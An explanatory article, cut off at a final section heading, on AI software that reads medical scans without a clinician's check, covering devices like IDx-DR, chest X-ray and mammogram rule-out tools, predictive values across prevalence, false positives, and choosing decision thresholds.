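# Diagnosing medical scans by AI without a clinician's check: validation, decision thresholds, false positives and oversight

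## What it means to diagnose a scan with no clinician checking

In autonomous diagnosis of medical scans, software interprets an X-ray, a mammogram, a photograph of the retina or another medical image, and issues a result that reaches the patient or the medical record without a clinician having looked at the image. With most AI products in radiology, a radiologist instead reads the scan alongside the software's output and signs the report.

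Few autonomous products exist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease, as the first in any field of medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018. The company Oxipit later obtained a European CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the EU, for software that reports chest X-rays with no abnormality. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained one for software that reports clearly normal mammograms. Alongside these narrow devices, people now send scans to general-purpose models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and get an opinion in ordinary sentences.

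Demand for AI that diagnoses scans without a clinician's check comes from a shortage of radiologists, who spend most of their time on normal images. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, though by Vara's count around 97% are normal. For chest X-rays, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) put the share with any abnormality at between 1% and 20% in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. Patients are less keen on autonomous AI. In one survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

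### One scan, from camera to message

IDx-DR is a useful example because the FDA published a description of its parts, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. In a primary care clinic, a staff member uses a specific camera, the Topcon NW400, to take two colour pictures of each eye of a patient with diabetes. One is centred on the optic disc and the other on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. The staff member may never have photographed an eye before the training course. A program on the clinic's computer sends the four images over a secure connection to the company's server. In a hospital, the images would usually come from an X-ray, CT or mammography machine through the image archive, but the later steps are much the same.

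The next step is pre-processing, in which software checks that the model can handle the file and puts it into the expected form, typically by resizing it and evening out its brightness. IDx-DR needs at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels per image. If the quality is too poor, the operator gets advice and tries again.

An AI model may receive less information than a radiologist has. Mirai, an open-source model that estimates breast cancer risk, accepts only two-dimensional mammograms. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran it on 114,229 screening exams from one US centre. For some of those exams, the radiologists who originally read them also had layered, three-dimensional images that Mirai did not have.

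The model is a neural network trained on earlier images. Given a new scan, it usually produces a single number, which is higher when disease is more likely. Mirai's number is the risk of cancer within one year. A general-purpose model produces text instead.

To turn a model's score into a diagnosis, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the system calls a scan positive. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, Mirai would have removed 36% of the exams from the radiologists' workload with the threshold at 0.05, and 75% of the same exams with it at 0.20. A general-purpose model that answers in prose has no visible threshold. A phrase such as "no obvious fracture" still classifies the scan, but the developer cannot adjust the cutoff without first getting the model to give a probability.

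In the last step, IDx-DR gives one of two results if the images are good enough. One reports more than mild diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels), with a referral to an eye specialist. The other is "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* reproduces both. If the images are not good enough, the system abstains, meaning it gives no result, and the FDA's instructions are to retest the patient or refer them immediately.

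In ordinary practice, a clinician looks at the image, weighs the software's output and decides what to report. With IDx-DR, a doctor still receives the result and advises the patient, but nobody has to interpret the photographs, so the doctor is in a poor position to notice a wrong result.

### The terms for counting errors

Suppose 100 patients have a scan, and 10 of them have the condition. The numbers here are invented for the purpose.

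| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the scan | 9 (true positives) | 18 (false positives) | 27 |
| System clears the scan | 1 (false negative) | 72 (true negatives) | 73 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of scanned people who have the condition, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system clears, here 72 of 90, or 80%.

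A patient who has just received a result needs to know how likely it is to be correct. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 9 of 27, or 33%. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, here 72 of 73, or about 99%. Two thirds of the people the system flags are healthy, even with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, because healthy people greatly outnumber sick people in the group.

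Changing the decision threshold moves people between the rows of the table. If the developer raises it, the system might flag 7 of the 10 ill patients and 6 of the 90 healthy ones. False alarms would fall by two thirds, but missed cases would rise from one to three.

The columns depend on a reference standard, the method a study uses to establish who has the condition. Bernstein and colleagues counted an exam as positive if a tissue sample confirmed breast cancer within 12 months.

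### What goes missing with the reader

A radiologist usually knows from the request form why a scan was ordered, and that reason changes what the image means. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. IDx-DR, by contrast, uses only the retinal photographs, according to a later FDA summary.

*Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost when scans are read without clinical information. Three radiologists read the CT scans of 84 patients, 64 of whom had cancer, first without clinical information and three months later with it. Their accuracy in detecting primary tumours rose from 77% to 87%. The study was small, and because the readers always saw the scans without the information first, familiarity with the scans may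 explain some of the gain. When the readers were assessed individually, only the least experienced showed a statistically significant improvement.

Comparisons between software and doctors can hide the loss of the patient's history, because researchers may withhold it from the doctor too. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, an emergency physician read chest X-rays without patient details, laboratory results or earlier images. The paper describes this as a controlled comparison rather than a reconstruction of emergency practice. Matching a doctor under those conditions does not show that the software would match the same doctor at work.

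Earlier scans show whether a finding has changed, and a shadow that has stayed the same for five years is probably harmless. In *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, from South Africa, 95.8% of radiologists said they compare with previous imaging when they have it. The scoping review *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists’ observer performance?* found six studies that measured how often radiologists called women back for more tests. In five of them, earlier mammograms lowered the rate, with a mean of 26.6% against 37.9% without. Both rates are far higher than in everyday practice (radiologists recalled about 9% of the exams in Bernstein and colleagues' data), so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. The review found no gain in sensitivity. Working without earlier scans therefore seems mainly to increase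 false alarms, and a developer can avoid some of them by building a model that takes earlier images as input.

An AI system that reads scans without a clinician can miss diseases it wasn't built to detect. The FDA warns that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk, and that patients should not rely on it to detect any other disease. A negative result therefore doesn't mean that a patient's eyes are healthy, though the patient could easily take it that way. In the retinal study *Ocular biomarkers*, the models were not trained to spot incidental disease, yet many of the people they wrongly flagged had some other clinically significant problem. Such false positives can help patients with other diseases, but only those the system flags.

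Finally, removing the clinician's check removes the second reading. Radiologists had missed 148 of the 864 cancers in Bernstein and colleagues' data, but a second reader makes partly different mistakes from the first, and departments discover problems through the disagreements between them. Nash and colleagues note that taking radiologists out of the process also ends the usual audits of discrepancies between reports.

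### Software that helps a reader and software that replaces one

Much of the confusion about "AI diagnosis" comes from using the term for very different products. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines several of them separately.

Some software marks a region of the image for the clinician to inspect. The regulation excludes using it to replace a radiologist's review or to recommend a diagnosis. Companies have sold such tools for mammography since the early 2000s, and Vara names false positives as their recurring problem. Other software estimates how suspicious an abnormality is, for example by rating a lesion as more or less likely to be cancer. Some tools both find and grade abnormalities, but the clinician still makes the diagnosis with either kind.

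Software that reorders a worklist alerts clinicians to urgent scans without marking any location in them. Under the regulation, it "does not remove cases from a reading queue", so if it misses a brain haemorrhage, a radiologist still reads the scan in its ordinary turn, but the patient is diagnosed later than if the software had flagged it.

A result is autonomous in practice if no one will look at the image before the patient acts on the answer. Product names are a poor guide to this. Vara calls its certified mode Autonomous Triage, but under US regulation triage software must leave every scan in the queue for a clinician to read. The scale of automation in *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* is more useful. At its middle level, software separates normal from abnormal scans and a radiologist validates the result, while at its top level there is no validation.

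### Three degrees of autonomy

Autonomous systems differ in how much they may decide, and so in which mistakes get through.

A rule-out system may issue only "normal" results on its own and must send every other scan to a clinician. For example, the breast-screening system that gained European certification in September 2026 reports the mammograms it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the rest. The Next Web reports that the certificate covers only organised screening and excludes women with symptoms. The error that reaches the patient unchecked is the false negative, the one person in the table whose disease the system missed. She gets the same letter as everyone else it cleared, and nobody has a reason to look again until the next screening round or until she has symptoms.

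The 18 false positives go to a radiologist, who can check the patient's history and earlier scans. But Nash and colleagues warn that a large number of wrongly flagged scans may bias the person reading them and lead to unnecessary investigations. A rule-out system also has to detect many kinds of abnormality, since a scan is normal only if nothing is wrong. In the chest X-ray studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed, the abnormal category included from 9 to 75 kinds of finding, and Nash and colleagues point out that the profession has no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray.

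A referral system, such as the retinal device that the FDA authorised in 2018, may itself tell a patient to see a specialist or have a further test. False alarms and missed disease both reach the patient unchecked, but false alarms are corrected sooner. All 18 people with a false alarm are told they may have an eye disease, and they bear the worry and cost of a visit, where a specialist examines them and corrects the mistake. The person with the missed disease goes home and is not due to be screened again for 12 months. Because the system checks for only one disease, a developer can at least measure both errors in advance.

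That is much harder with a system that gives a full diagnostic opinion. For example, a patient might upload a knee MRI to a chatbot, or a developer might build an app that forwards each image to a general-purpose model and displays the reply. The reply may name a disease, judge its severity and suggest treatment. Every kind of error can get through, including some that don't fit in the table, such as naming the wrong disease or the wrong side of the body, reporting a finding that is not in the image, or giving reassurance about something the model never assessed. Sensitivity and specificity can be defined only for a stated condition, and here nobody has stated one.

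It is not clear how many people use the models this way. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that hundreds of millions of people a week turn to ChatGPT for health advice. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a March poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Neither figure counts scans separately. A positive result from IDx-DR sends the patient to an eye specialist, but after a chatbot's reply the patient decides whether a clinician ever sees the image.

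## Estimating false positives from accuracy and prevalence

In the invented table of 100 patients, the system had 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, yet two thirds of the people it flagged were healthy. That share depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, so anyone who knows all three can estimate the false positives before the system is used.

### From accuracy to predictive value

Prevalence is the share of people scanned who have the condition, and sensitivity is the fraction of those people the system flags, so true positives make up sensitivity × prevalence of all scans. Specificity is the fraction of people without the condition whom the system correctly clears, so false positives make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) of all scans. Dividing the true positives by all the positives gives the first formula, and the same reasoning for cleared scans gives the second.

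Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Negative predictive value = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) ÷ (specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence)

Suppose a system with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 10,000 scans from each of three groups. The condition it checks for is present in 20% of patients at a specialist clinic, 1% of people in a screening programme, and 0.1% of apparently healthy people checked for a rare disease.

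| Per 10,000 scans | 20% prevalence | 1% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 2,000 | 100 | 10 |
| True positives | 1,900 | 95 | 9.5 |
| False positives | 800 | 990 | 999 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.6% | 99.94% | 99.99% |

The number of false positives changes little across the three groups, because most people in each are healthy. The number of true positives falls two-hundredfold from the clinic to the search for a rare disease. As a result, a positive result is correct about 70% of the time in the clinic, 9% in the screening programme and 1% in the search for a rare disease.

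Better sensitivity does little to raise the chance that a positive result is correct. If the system caught every case in the screening programme, its positive predictive value would rise only from 8.8% to 9.2%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would increase it to 49%, because false positives would fall from 990 to 99. For the rare disease, the positive predictive value would be only about 9% even at 99% specificity.

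A high negative predictive value is easy to reach when few people are ill. At 1% prevalence, a program that called every scan normal would reach 99%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds, the number of people with the condition for each person without it. A positive result multiplies the odds by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is 9.5 here. At 1% prevalence, the odds are 1 to 99 before the scan and 9.5 to 99 after a positive result, which is again a probability of 8.8%. A negative result multiplies the odds by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, which here divides them by 18. Statisticians call these multipliers likelihood ratios.

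### Why a more sensitive system cleared a larger share of abnormal scans

Studies of chest X-ray software cover both ends of the prevalence range. *Post-deployment performance of a deep learning algorithm* (AlJasmi, Ghonim and colleagues, 2024) compared a program called qXR with radiologists' readings of 1.3 million X-rays from visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial tool on patients at four Danish hospitals, including emergency patients and inpatients. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device in recognizing normal chest radiographs* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) ran a later version of qXR on X-rays that family doctors and outpatient clinics had requested from an English hospital group. Several employees of Qure.ai, which makes qXR, co-wrote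 the Emirati and English studies.

| | UAE visa centres | English outpatients | Danish hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,309,443 | 522 | 1,529 |
| Prevalence of abnormal scans | 1.5% | 12.3% | 71.9% |
| Sensitivity | 96.2% | 96.9% | 99.1% |
| Specificity | 72.5% | 75.6% | 28.0% |
| True positives | 18,883 | 62 | 1,090 |
| False positives | 354,308 | 112 | 309 |
| Positive predictive value | 5.1% | 35.6% | 77.9% |
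| Scans cleared | 936,252 | 348 | 130 |
| Abnormal scans among those cleared | 749 | 2 | 10 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.92% | 99.4% | 92.3% |

The Emirati counts come from the review by Vasilev and colleagues, who calculated them from published percentages. AlJasmi and colleagues' own counts are slightly lower (354,100 false positives and 737 missed) but give the same values for both predictive values.

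qXR had almost the same sensitivity and specificity in the UAE and England, but a positive result was seven times as likely to be right in England because abnormal X-rays were about eight times as common there. In the UAE, the program flagged 19 normal scans for every abnormal one. With a rule-out system, radiologists would have had to read and dismiss those normal scans. A referral system would have sent more than 350,000 people with normal X-rays for further tests.

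The Danish tool missed fewer than 1% of abnormal scans, against almost 4% in the UAE, yet 1 in 13 of the scans it cleared was abnormal, against 1 in 1,250. This is because abnormal X-rays were far more common among the Danish patients. A "normal" result from the Danish tool was stronger evidence, cutting the odds of an abnormality 31-fold, compared with 19-fold in the UAE. But the Danish patients started with odds of 2.6 to 1 in favour of an abnormal X-ray, and the UAE visa applicants with odds of 1 to 66. Dividing the first by 31 leaves 1 abnormal scan for every 12 normal ones, and dividing the second by 19 leaves 1 for every 1,250. The Danish sample also contained only 429 normal scans, and the tool cleared just 120 of them, so its ten misses made up a large share of the scans it cleared.

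If the Danish tool had been as accurate at the visa centres as it was in Denmark, only about 1 in 2,000 of the scans it cleared would have been abnormal, but it would have flagged 72% of the healthy applicants. Its accuracy would probably have been different, though, because the median age was 35 in the UAE and 69 in Denmark, and qXR's specificity among the visa applicants fell from 78% at ages 18 to 35 to 37% over 65. Vasilev and colleagues found that the type of population, general or hospital, accounted for the differences between the studies they pooled. Putting a new prevalence into the formula while keeping the old sensitivity and specificity therefore gives only a first estimate. Kumar and colleagues made such an estimate from their own results and found that the negative predictive value would drop from 99.4% to 89% if only a quarter of the X-rays were normal.

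The totals also depend on what counts as abnormal. A 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays*, describes the ten Danish misses. One was pneumonia, which the radiologist's original report had also missed. The other nine were minor findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. If only critical findings counted, the tool would have wrongly cleared 1 scan in 130.

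Some findings counted as false positives may be real. AlJasmi and colleagues suggest that qXR flagged real but unimportant findings, such as old rib fractures and long-standing nodules. Their reference standard was a single radiologist's reading with no clinical confirmation. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Acute Heart Failure on Acute Chest CT Scans* (2025), a chest radiologist re-examined 64 supposed false positives and judged that the software was right in 24. The radiologist re-examined only cases where the software and the original label disagreed, so the review could lower the error count but not raise it.

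A false positive can be associated with a higher risk of later disease. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* covers almost 500,000 Swedish women and reports that 11.3% of those with a false-positive mammogram developed breast cancer within 20 years, compared with 7.3% of the others.

### Checking one scan for many findings

Rule-out software flags a scan if any one of its checks is positive, so every extra finding that it looks for adds false positives.

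Suppose a system checks for 14 findings, each with 95% specificity, and its errors on different findings are independent. The probability that a healthy person avoids a false alarm is 0.95 for one finding and 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, for all 14. About 51% of healthy people would therefore receive at least one false alarm. White and Algeri (2023) use the general form of this calculation in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, multiplying together the probabilities of passing each test and subtracting the product from one.

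With 99% specificity for each finding, 13% of healthy people would have a false alarm. Holding the total to 5% would require a specificity of about 99.6% for each finding. The specificity for each finding can also be estimated from the overall figure. AlJasmi and colleagues list 12 kinds of abnormality that qXR looks for. If the errors were independent, an overall specificity of 72.5% would mean a specificity of about 97.4% for each. A developer could report 97.4% for every finding even though the product flags more than a quarter of normal scans.

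In practice the errors are probably not independent. All the checks use the same image, and an old scar or a badly positioned patient can mislead several of them at once. *Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2025) reports that findings in the heart and lungs tend to occur together. This makes correlated errors in healthy people likely, but it is not a measurement of them.

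When errors tend to fall on the same people, fewer people have a false alarm. Suppose 10% of healthy people have a confusing image, on which each of the 14 checks errs 32% of the time, and each check errs 2% of the time on everyone else. The average specificity is still 95%, but the share of healthy people with at least one false alarm is 32%, compared with 51% if errors were independent. That share would be 5% if all 14 checks always erred on the same people, and 70% if no two ever did. The average is 0.7 false alarms per healthy person in every case, so when errors are correlated, fewer people have a false alarm but each of them has more findings to follow up on average. A validation study therefore has to count the healthy people with any false alarm, because the specificity of each finding isn't enough to calculate that number.

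False alarms may also come mostly from a few types of finding. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities as Support for Young Radiologists* (2026), software marked 730 findings on X-rays where a senior radiologist marked 600. Most of the excess came from nodules, of which the software marked 173 and the radiologist 92. The software marked fewer enlarged hearts than the radiologist, 43 against 56. A developer could therefore start by improving nodule detection.

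False positives also build up when people have the same test repeatedly. White and Algeri put the false-positive rate of a single mammogram at 4.9% and of a low-dose lung CT at 20.7%. They estimated that a healthy woman who follows US screening advice for cancers and sexually transmitted infections has an 85.5% chance of at least one false positive in her lifetime, and a healthy man a 38.9% chance. They assumed that each result is independent of the last, so the true chance is lower if the same harmless shadow causes a false positive at every visit.

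Small losses of specificity matter more when a test is repeated. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* modelled a stool test every two years from age 50 to 74. At 98% specificity, about 18% of people without bowel tumours would have at least one false positive. At 95% specificity, about 40% would.

### What happens after a false positive

Radiologists who read the flagged scans catch many false alarms before they reach patients. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) summarises studies of software that looks for lung nodules on chest X-rays. The software's false-positive rates were 5.8% to 27.6% on its own and 2.4% to 12.6% with radiologists' oversight. These ranges come from a secondary summary, but they suggest that radiologists remove roughly half of the false alarms, which a referral system would pass on to patients.

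A false alarm usually leads first to a recall for more imaging, and sometimes then to a biopsy. Over ten years of annual mammograms, 11% to 12% of US women receive at least one false-positive recommendation for a biopsy, according to *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*. With a mammogram every two years, the figure is about 7%. White and Algeri cite evidence that false positives cause stress, strain personal relationships and make people less likely to attend their next screening.

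Whole-body MRI of people without symptoms gives some idea of what can happen when a scan covers almost the whole body and the people scanned are mostly well. Radiologists read these scans, so the figures don't measure any AI's accuracy. Tools for Practice's *Whole-Body MRI for Cancer Screening* (2026), an evidence summary for Canadian family doctors, reports that 94% of people have some abnormality on the scan, up to 30% need more tests, and between 1.1% and 1.6% turn out to have cancer. *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* (Kierans, Hentel and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2% and 22% of people had a biopsy in the studies it reviewed.

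Kierans and colleagues describe two false positives in detail. In a 54-year-old, the scan showed a 4.2 cm mass that might have been in the stomach. A second MRI with contrast dye a week later showed a harmless growth of blood vessels in the liver. In a 38-year-old, a 1.4 cm spot in the stomach led to a CT scan, which seemed to confirm a tumour, and then to an endoscopy and a biopsy. The spot was normal pancreatic tissue in an unusual place. Only the second patient had an invasive procedure, because the follow-up scan did not rule out a tumour.

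A result can harm a patient before any further test. Kierans and colleagues retell one patient's account of receiving her MRI report through an online portal at 8:30 in the evening. It mentioned a "splenic artery aneurysm", a bulge in the artery to the spleen. Her consultation was at least a day away, and she had no number to call. After an online search, she believed she had a 10% chance of imminent rupture and death, and she drove to the emergency department in a panic. Software that sends its findings straight to patients will cause similar distress to many people unless someone is available to explain the findings.

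Health systems and insurers pay for much of the follow-up. In a German study of 5,019 people that Kierans and colleagues cite, outpatient care cost 11.6% more over the next two years for those who had a whole-body MRI. Costs were higher even for people whose scans showed nothing, so false positives cannot explain all of the difference.

Specificity does not measure a separate problem, the treatment of harmless disease. In the early 2000s, doctors in South Korea used ultrasound to screen people without symptoms for thyroid cancer. Diagnoses rose 15-fold but deaths from the disease did not fall, and many people had operations they did not need. Their tumours were real, so they counted as true positives. An AI system that found every such tumour would have perfect sensitivity and still harm people by leading to unnecessary operations.

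Some radiologists think the warnings about incidental findings go too far. Guniganti and Kierans (2026), in *Reply to Letter to the Editor*, point out that only 10% to 25% of whole-body scans have findings that are clinically significant or need follow-up. In their experience, most of the rest cause little distress when staff explain them well. They give no measurements of distress, and nurse practitioners deliver the results in their programme, so their experience does not apply to a system with no clinician between the scan and the patient.

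Chodakiewitz, Durand and Exuzides work for Prenuvo, a company that sells whole-body MRI scans. In *Clarifying interpretation of cancer detection utility from whole-body MRI* (2025), they report that these scans find cancer in 1.6% to 2.2% of people, compared with 0.4% to 0.5% for mammograms and about 1% for lung CT in heavy smokers. In their own group of patients, 68% of the cancers were in organs with no established screening test.

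The comparison is not quite fair, because a first scan finds cancers that have built up over years, while many mammograms are repeat screens. A higher yield also doesn't show that the patients lived longer. As Dr. Dontchos argues in RSNA's *Whole-Body MRI Expands, Leaving Patients Weighing Risks*, nobody has followed these patients to learn whether the cancers would have affected their lives. Tools for Practice found no randomised trials and no data on deaths.

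### Confirming a positive result with a second test

The standard remedy for a low positive predictive value is to give a second test to everyone the first one flags. In the screening example with 1% prevalence, the first test flagged 95 people with the condition and 990 without it. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag 90 of the 95 and 99 of the 990, raising the positive predictive value from 9% to 48%. A third such test would raise it to about 90%.

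Every extra test also misses some true cases. One test finds 95% of the people with the condition, two in a row find 90%, and three find 86%. At 0.1% prevalence, more than nine in ten confirmed positives are still false after two tests.

Tuberculosis screening can use a second test to reduce false positives. The first test, a chest X-ray, is quick and fairly sensitive but also flags many other lung problems. The second looks for the bacteria's genetic material in sputum, the mucus that people cough up. *Prevalence of Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra Trace Call Results and Associated Risk Factors* describes screening events in Viet Nam at which 16,698 people had an X-ray and 1,942 of the X-rays were abnormal. Staff did 1,729 sputum tests, some of them on people with normal X-rays, and 185 were positive. They retested most people with a very faint positive, and 142 people in total had confirmed tuberculosis.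 Without the second test, health workers could have told well over a thousand people without the disease that they might have it.

The second test cannot identify anyone the X-ray missed. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* (2026) found that X-rays picked up an average of 83% of the cases that laboratories later confirmed, but only 49% in Malawi.

A second test also helps far less if it errs on the same patients as the first. Suppose that half of the 990 false positives come from a visible feature such as an old scar, and that the second test flags all of these and 10% of the rest. It then wrongly confirms about 545 people instead of 99, and the positive predictive value rises only to 14%. This value depends on the second test's specificity among the people the first test wrongly flagged, which may be much lower than the overall specificity its manufacturer reports. The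 sputum test has an advantage here because it does not use the image. A second AI model that reads the same X-ray may make the same errors as the first, particularly if developers trained both on similar data.

For chest X-rays, Vasilev and colleagues describe a proposal for two independent AI devices to read every scan, with the final decision "favoring the patient". If that means flagging a scan whenever either device does, fewer cases would be missed but false alarms would increase. If each device had 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and their errors were independent, the pair would have 99.75% sensitivity and 81% specificity. At 1% prevalence, only 5% of positive results would be correct. Vasilev and colleagues expect the scheme to eliminate clinically significant errors completely, but that would require the two devices never to miss disease in the same patient.

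### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

Many developers deliberately accept many false positives. Kumar et al. and AlJasmi et al. argue that a missed abnormality is more harmful than a false positive when software reports normal X-rays on its own. Their argument depends on a radiologist checking the scans the software flags, as with a rule-out system.

Without that check, flagging scans does more good than harm only if the benefit of finding one case outweighs the harm of all the false alarms that come with it. In the example with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, there are 0.4 false alarms for each case found at 20% prevalence, about 10 at 1% and about 105 at 0.1%. Among the UAE visa applicants, there were 19. Screening healthy people for a disease with 0.1% prevalence is therefore worthwhile in this example only if finding a case does over 100 times as much good as a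 false alarm does harm.

Many false positives can be acceptable when the disease is serious, treatment works better early and the next test is cheap and safe. Tuberculosis meets these conditions, and it spreads to other people. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening for tuberculosis* (2026) cites a study in rural Nigeria in which one setting of the software found 89.4% of cases and led to 435 sputum tests, while a more sensitive setting would have needed 738. Some programmes have since moved to the more sensitive setting because they would rather pay for extra sputum tests than miss people with tuberculosis. Thyroid screening in South Korea did not meet these conditions, because finding the tumours did not reduce deaths and the next step was often surgery.

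Prevalence can also determine whether scanning is worthwhile when the follow-up tests are invasive. *Optimizing whole-body MRI for early cancer detection in Li-Fraumeni syndrome* studied people with an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of cancer. Radiologists recommended 43 further tests, and of the 36 that patients had completed, 10 found a malignant tumour. In people at ordinary risk, the figures in Tools for Practice imply about one cancer for every 20 people who need more tests, if 30% of those scanned do. False alarms are still unpleasant for people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, but there are far fewer of them for each cancer found.

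Counting every missed case as equally bad can also mislead. One of the two abnormal X-rays that qXR cleared in the English study showed a lung cancer, while the other patient's follow-up CT was normal. In a later study by Plesner's group, AI's misses were, on average, potentially more severe for the patient than those in radiologists' reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*. Plesner thought this was likely because the AI lacked clinical context.

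## Setting the decision threshold

The calculations so far used fixed values for a system's sensitivity and specificity. A developer can raise one and lower the other by moving the decision threshold, and an autonomous system then applies that threshold to every patient.

### One model, many pairs of sensitivity and specificity

If the threshold is above the highest score the model gives any scan, the system flags nobody, so its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%. As the developer lowers the threshold, the system flags more people with the condition and more people without it, until it flags everyone. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the results at every threshold, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) on the horizontal axis.

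The table shows three thresholds for one hypothetical model that reads 10,000 screening scans at 1% prevalence. The system in the previous section used the 95% setting.

| Setting | Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity | 90% | 95 | 5 | 990 | 8.8% |
| 80% sensitivity | 98% | 80 | 20 | 198 | 29% |
| 60% sensitivity | 99.6% | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60% |

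The usual summary of an ROC curve is the area under it. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. All three settings lie on a curve with an area of about 0.98. The area measures how well the model ranks patients and does not depend on the threshold, so it does not help in choosing between a setting that gives 990 false alarms and one that gives 40.

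The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on prevalence. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) count this as an advantage, because researchers can test a model on a collection with many abnormal scans. But the number of false alarms that a lower threshold adds for each extra case it detects does depend on prevalence.

Lowering the decision threshold finds more cases but raises more false alarms. In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues (2024) ran Google's software on the chest X-rays of 1,827 adults in Lusaka, Zambia, 192 of whom had tuberculosis according to laboratory tests of their sputum. The area under the curve was 0.87. Of the two thresholds the researchers had fixed in advance, a score of 0.305 gave 87% sensitivity and 70% specificity,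 and a score of 0.465 gave 78% sensitivity and 82% specificity. The lower threshold therefore found about 17 more people with tuberculosis and raised about 196 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra case. At 1% prevalence, the same change of threshold would add 132 false alarms for each extra case.

### Sensitivity targets and limits on alerts

Many programmes start from a sensitivity target. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) set targets of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for tuberculosis software. Kazemzadeh and colleagues used a pilot group of 493 patients to choose a threshold of 0.305 with these targets in mind. In the main study the software met the specificity target but reached only 87% sensitivity. Chance could explain the shortfall. If tuberculosis was as common in the pilot as in the main study, the pilot included only about 50 people with the disease, and an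 estimate of 90% sensitivity from 50 people can be wrong by about 8 percentage points in either direction. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of reaching 90% therefore has to aim higher in the pilot and accept more false alarms. The most sensitive of the ten radiologists who read the same X-rays found 84% of cases, with 68% specificity.

A sensitivity target does not reflect the consequences of false alarms. In the invented screening programme, only the setting with 95% sensitivity meets a 90% target, and it produces 990 false alarms for staff to deal with.

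A programme with limited capacity for follow-up tests can instead set the threshold to fit that capacity. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) did this in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. The software scored each chest X-ray from 0 to 100, and people above the threshold gave a sputum sample for a genetic test. The laboratory could test 30 people a day and the team screened up to 87, so the software could refer at most 35% of those screened.

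The team ran the software on 641 earlier X-rays and sorted the scores. At a threshold of 27, the software would have referred 35% of people, the same share as radiologists had. The team started at 25 to miss fewer cases. Within two weeks the software was referring 37.5% of people, so the team raised the threshold to 28. The rate then stayed between 32% and 34%.

This method needs only the scores, so a programme can use it before it knows who has the disease. But the cap limits the number of alerts however many people are ill. If tuberculosis became much more common in Tondo, more people would have high scores, and the team would have to raise the threshold to stay under the cap just when there were more cases to find. The cap can rise if testing capacity grows, and MSF bought two more testing machines and hired two technicians.

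### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

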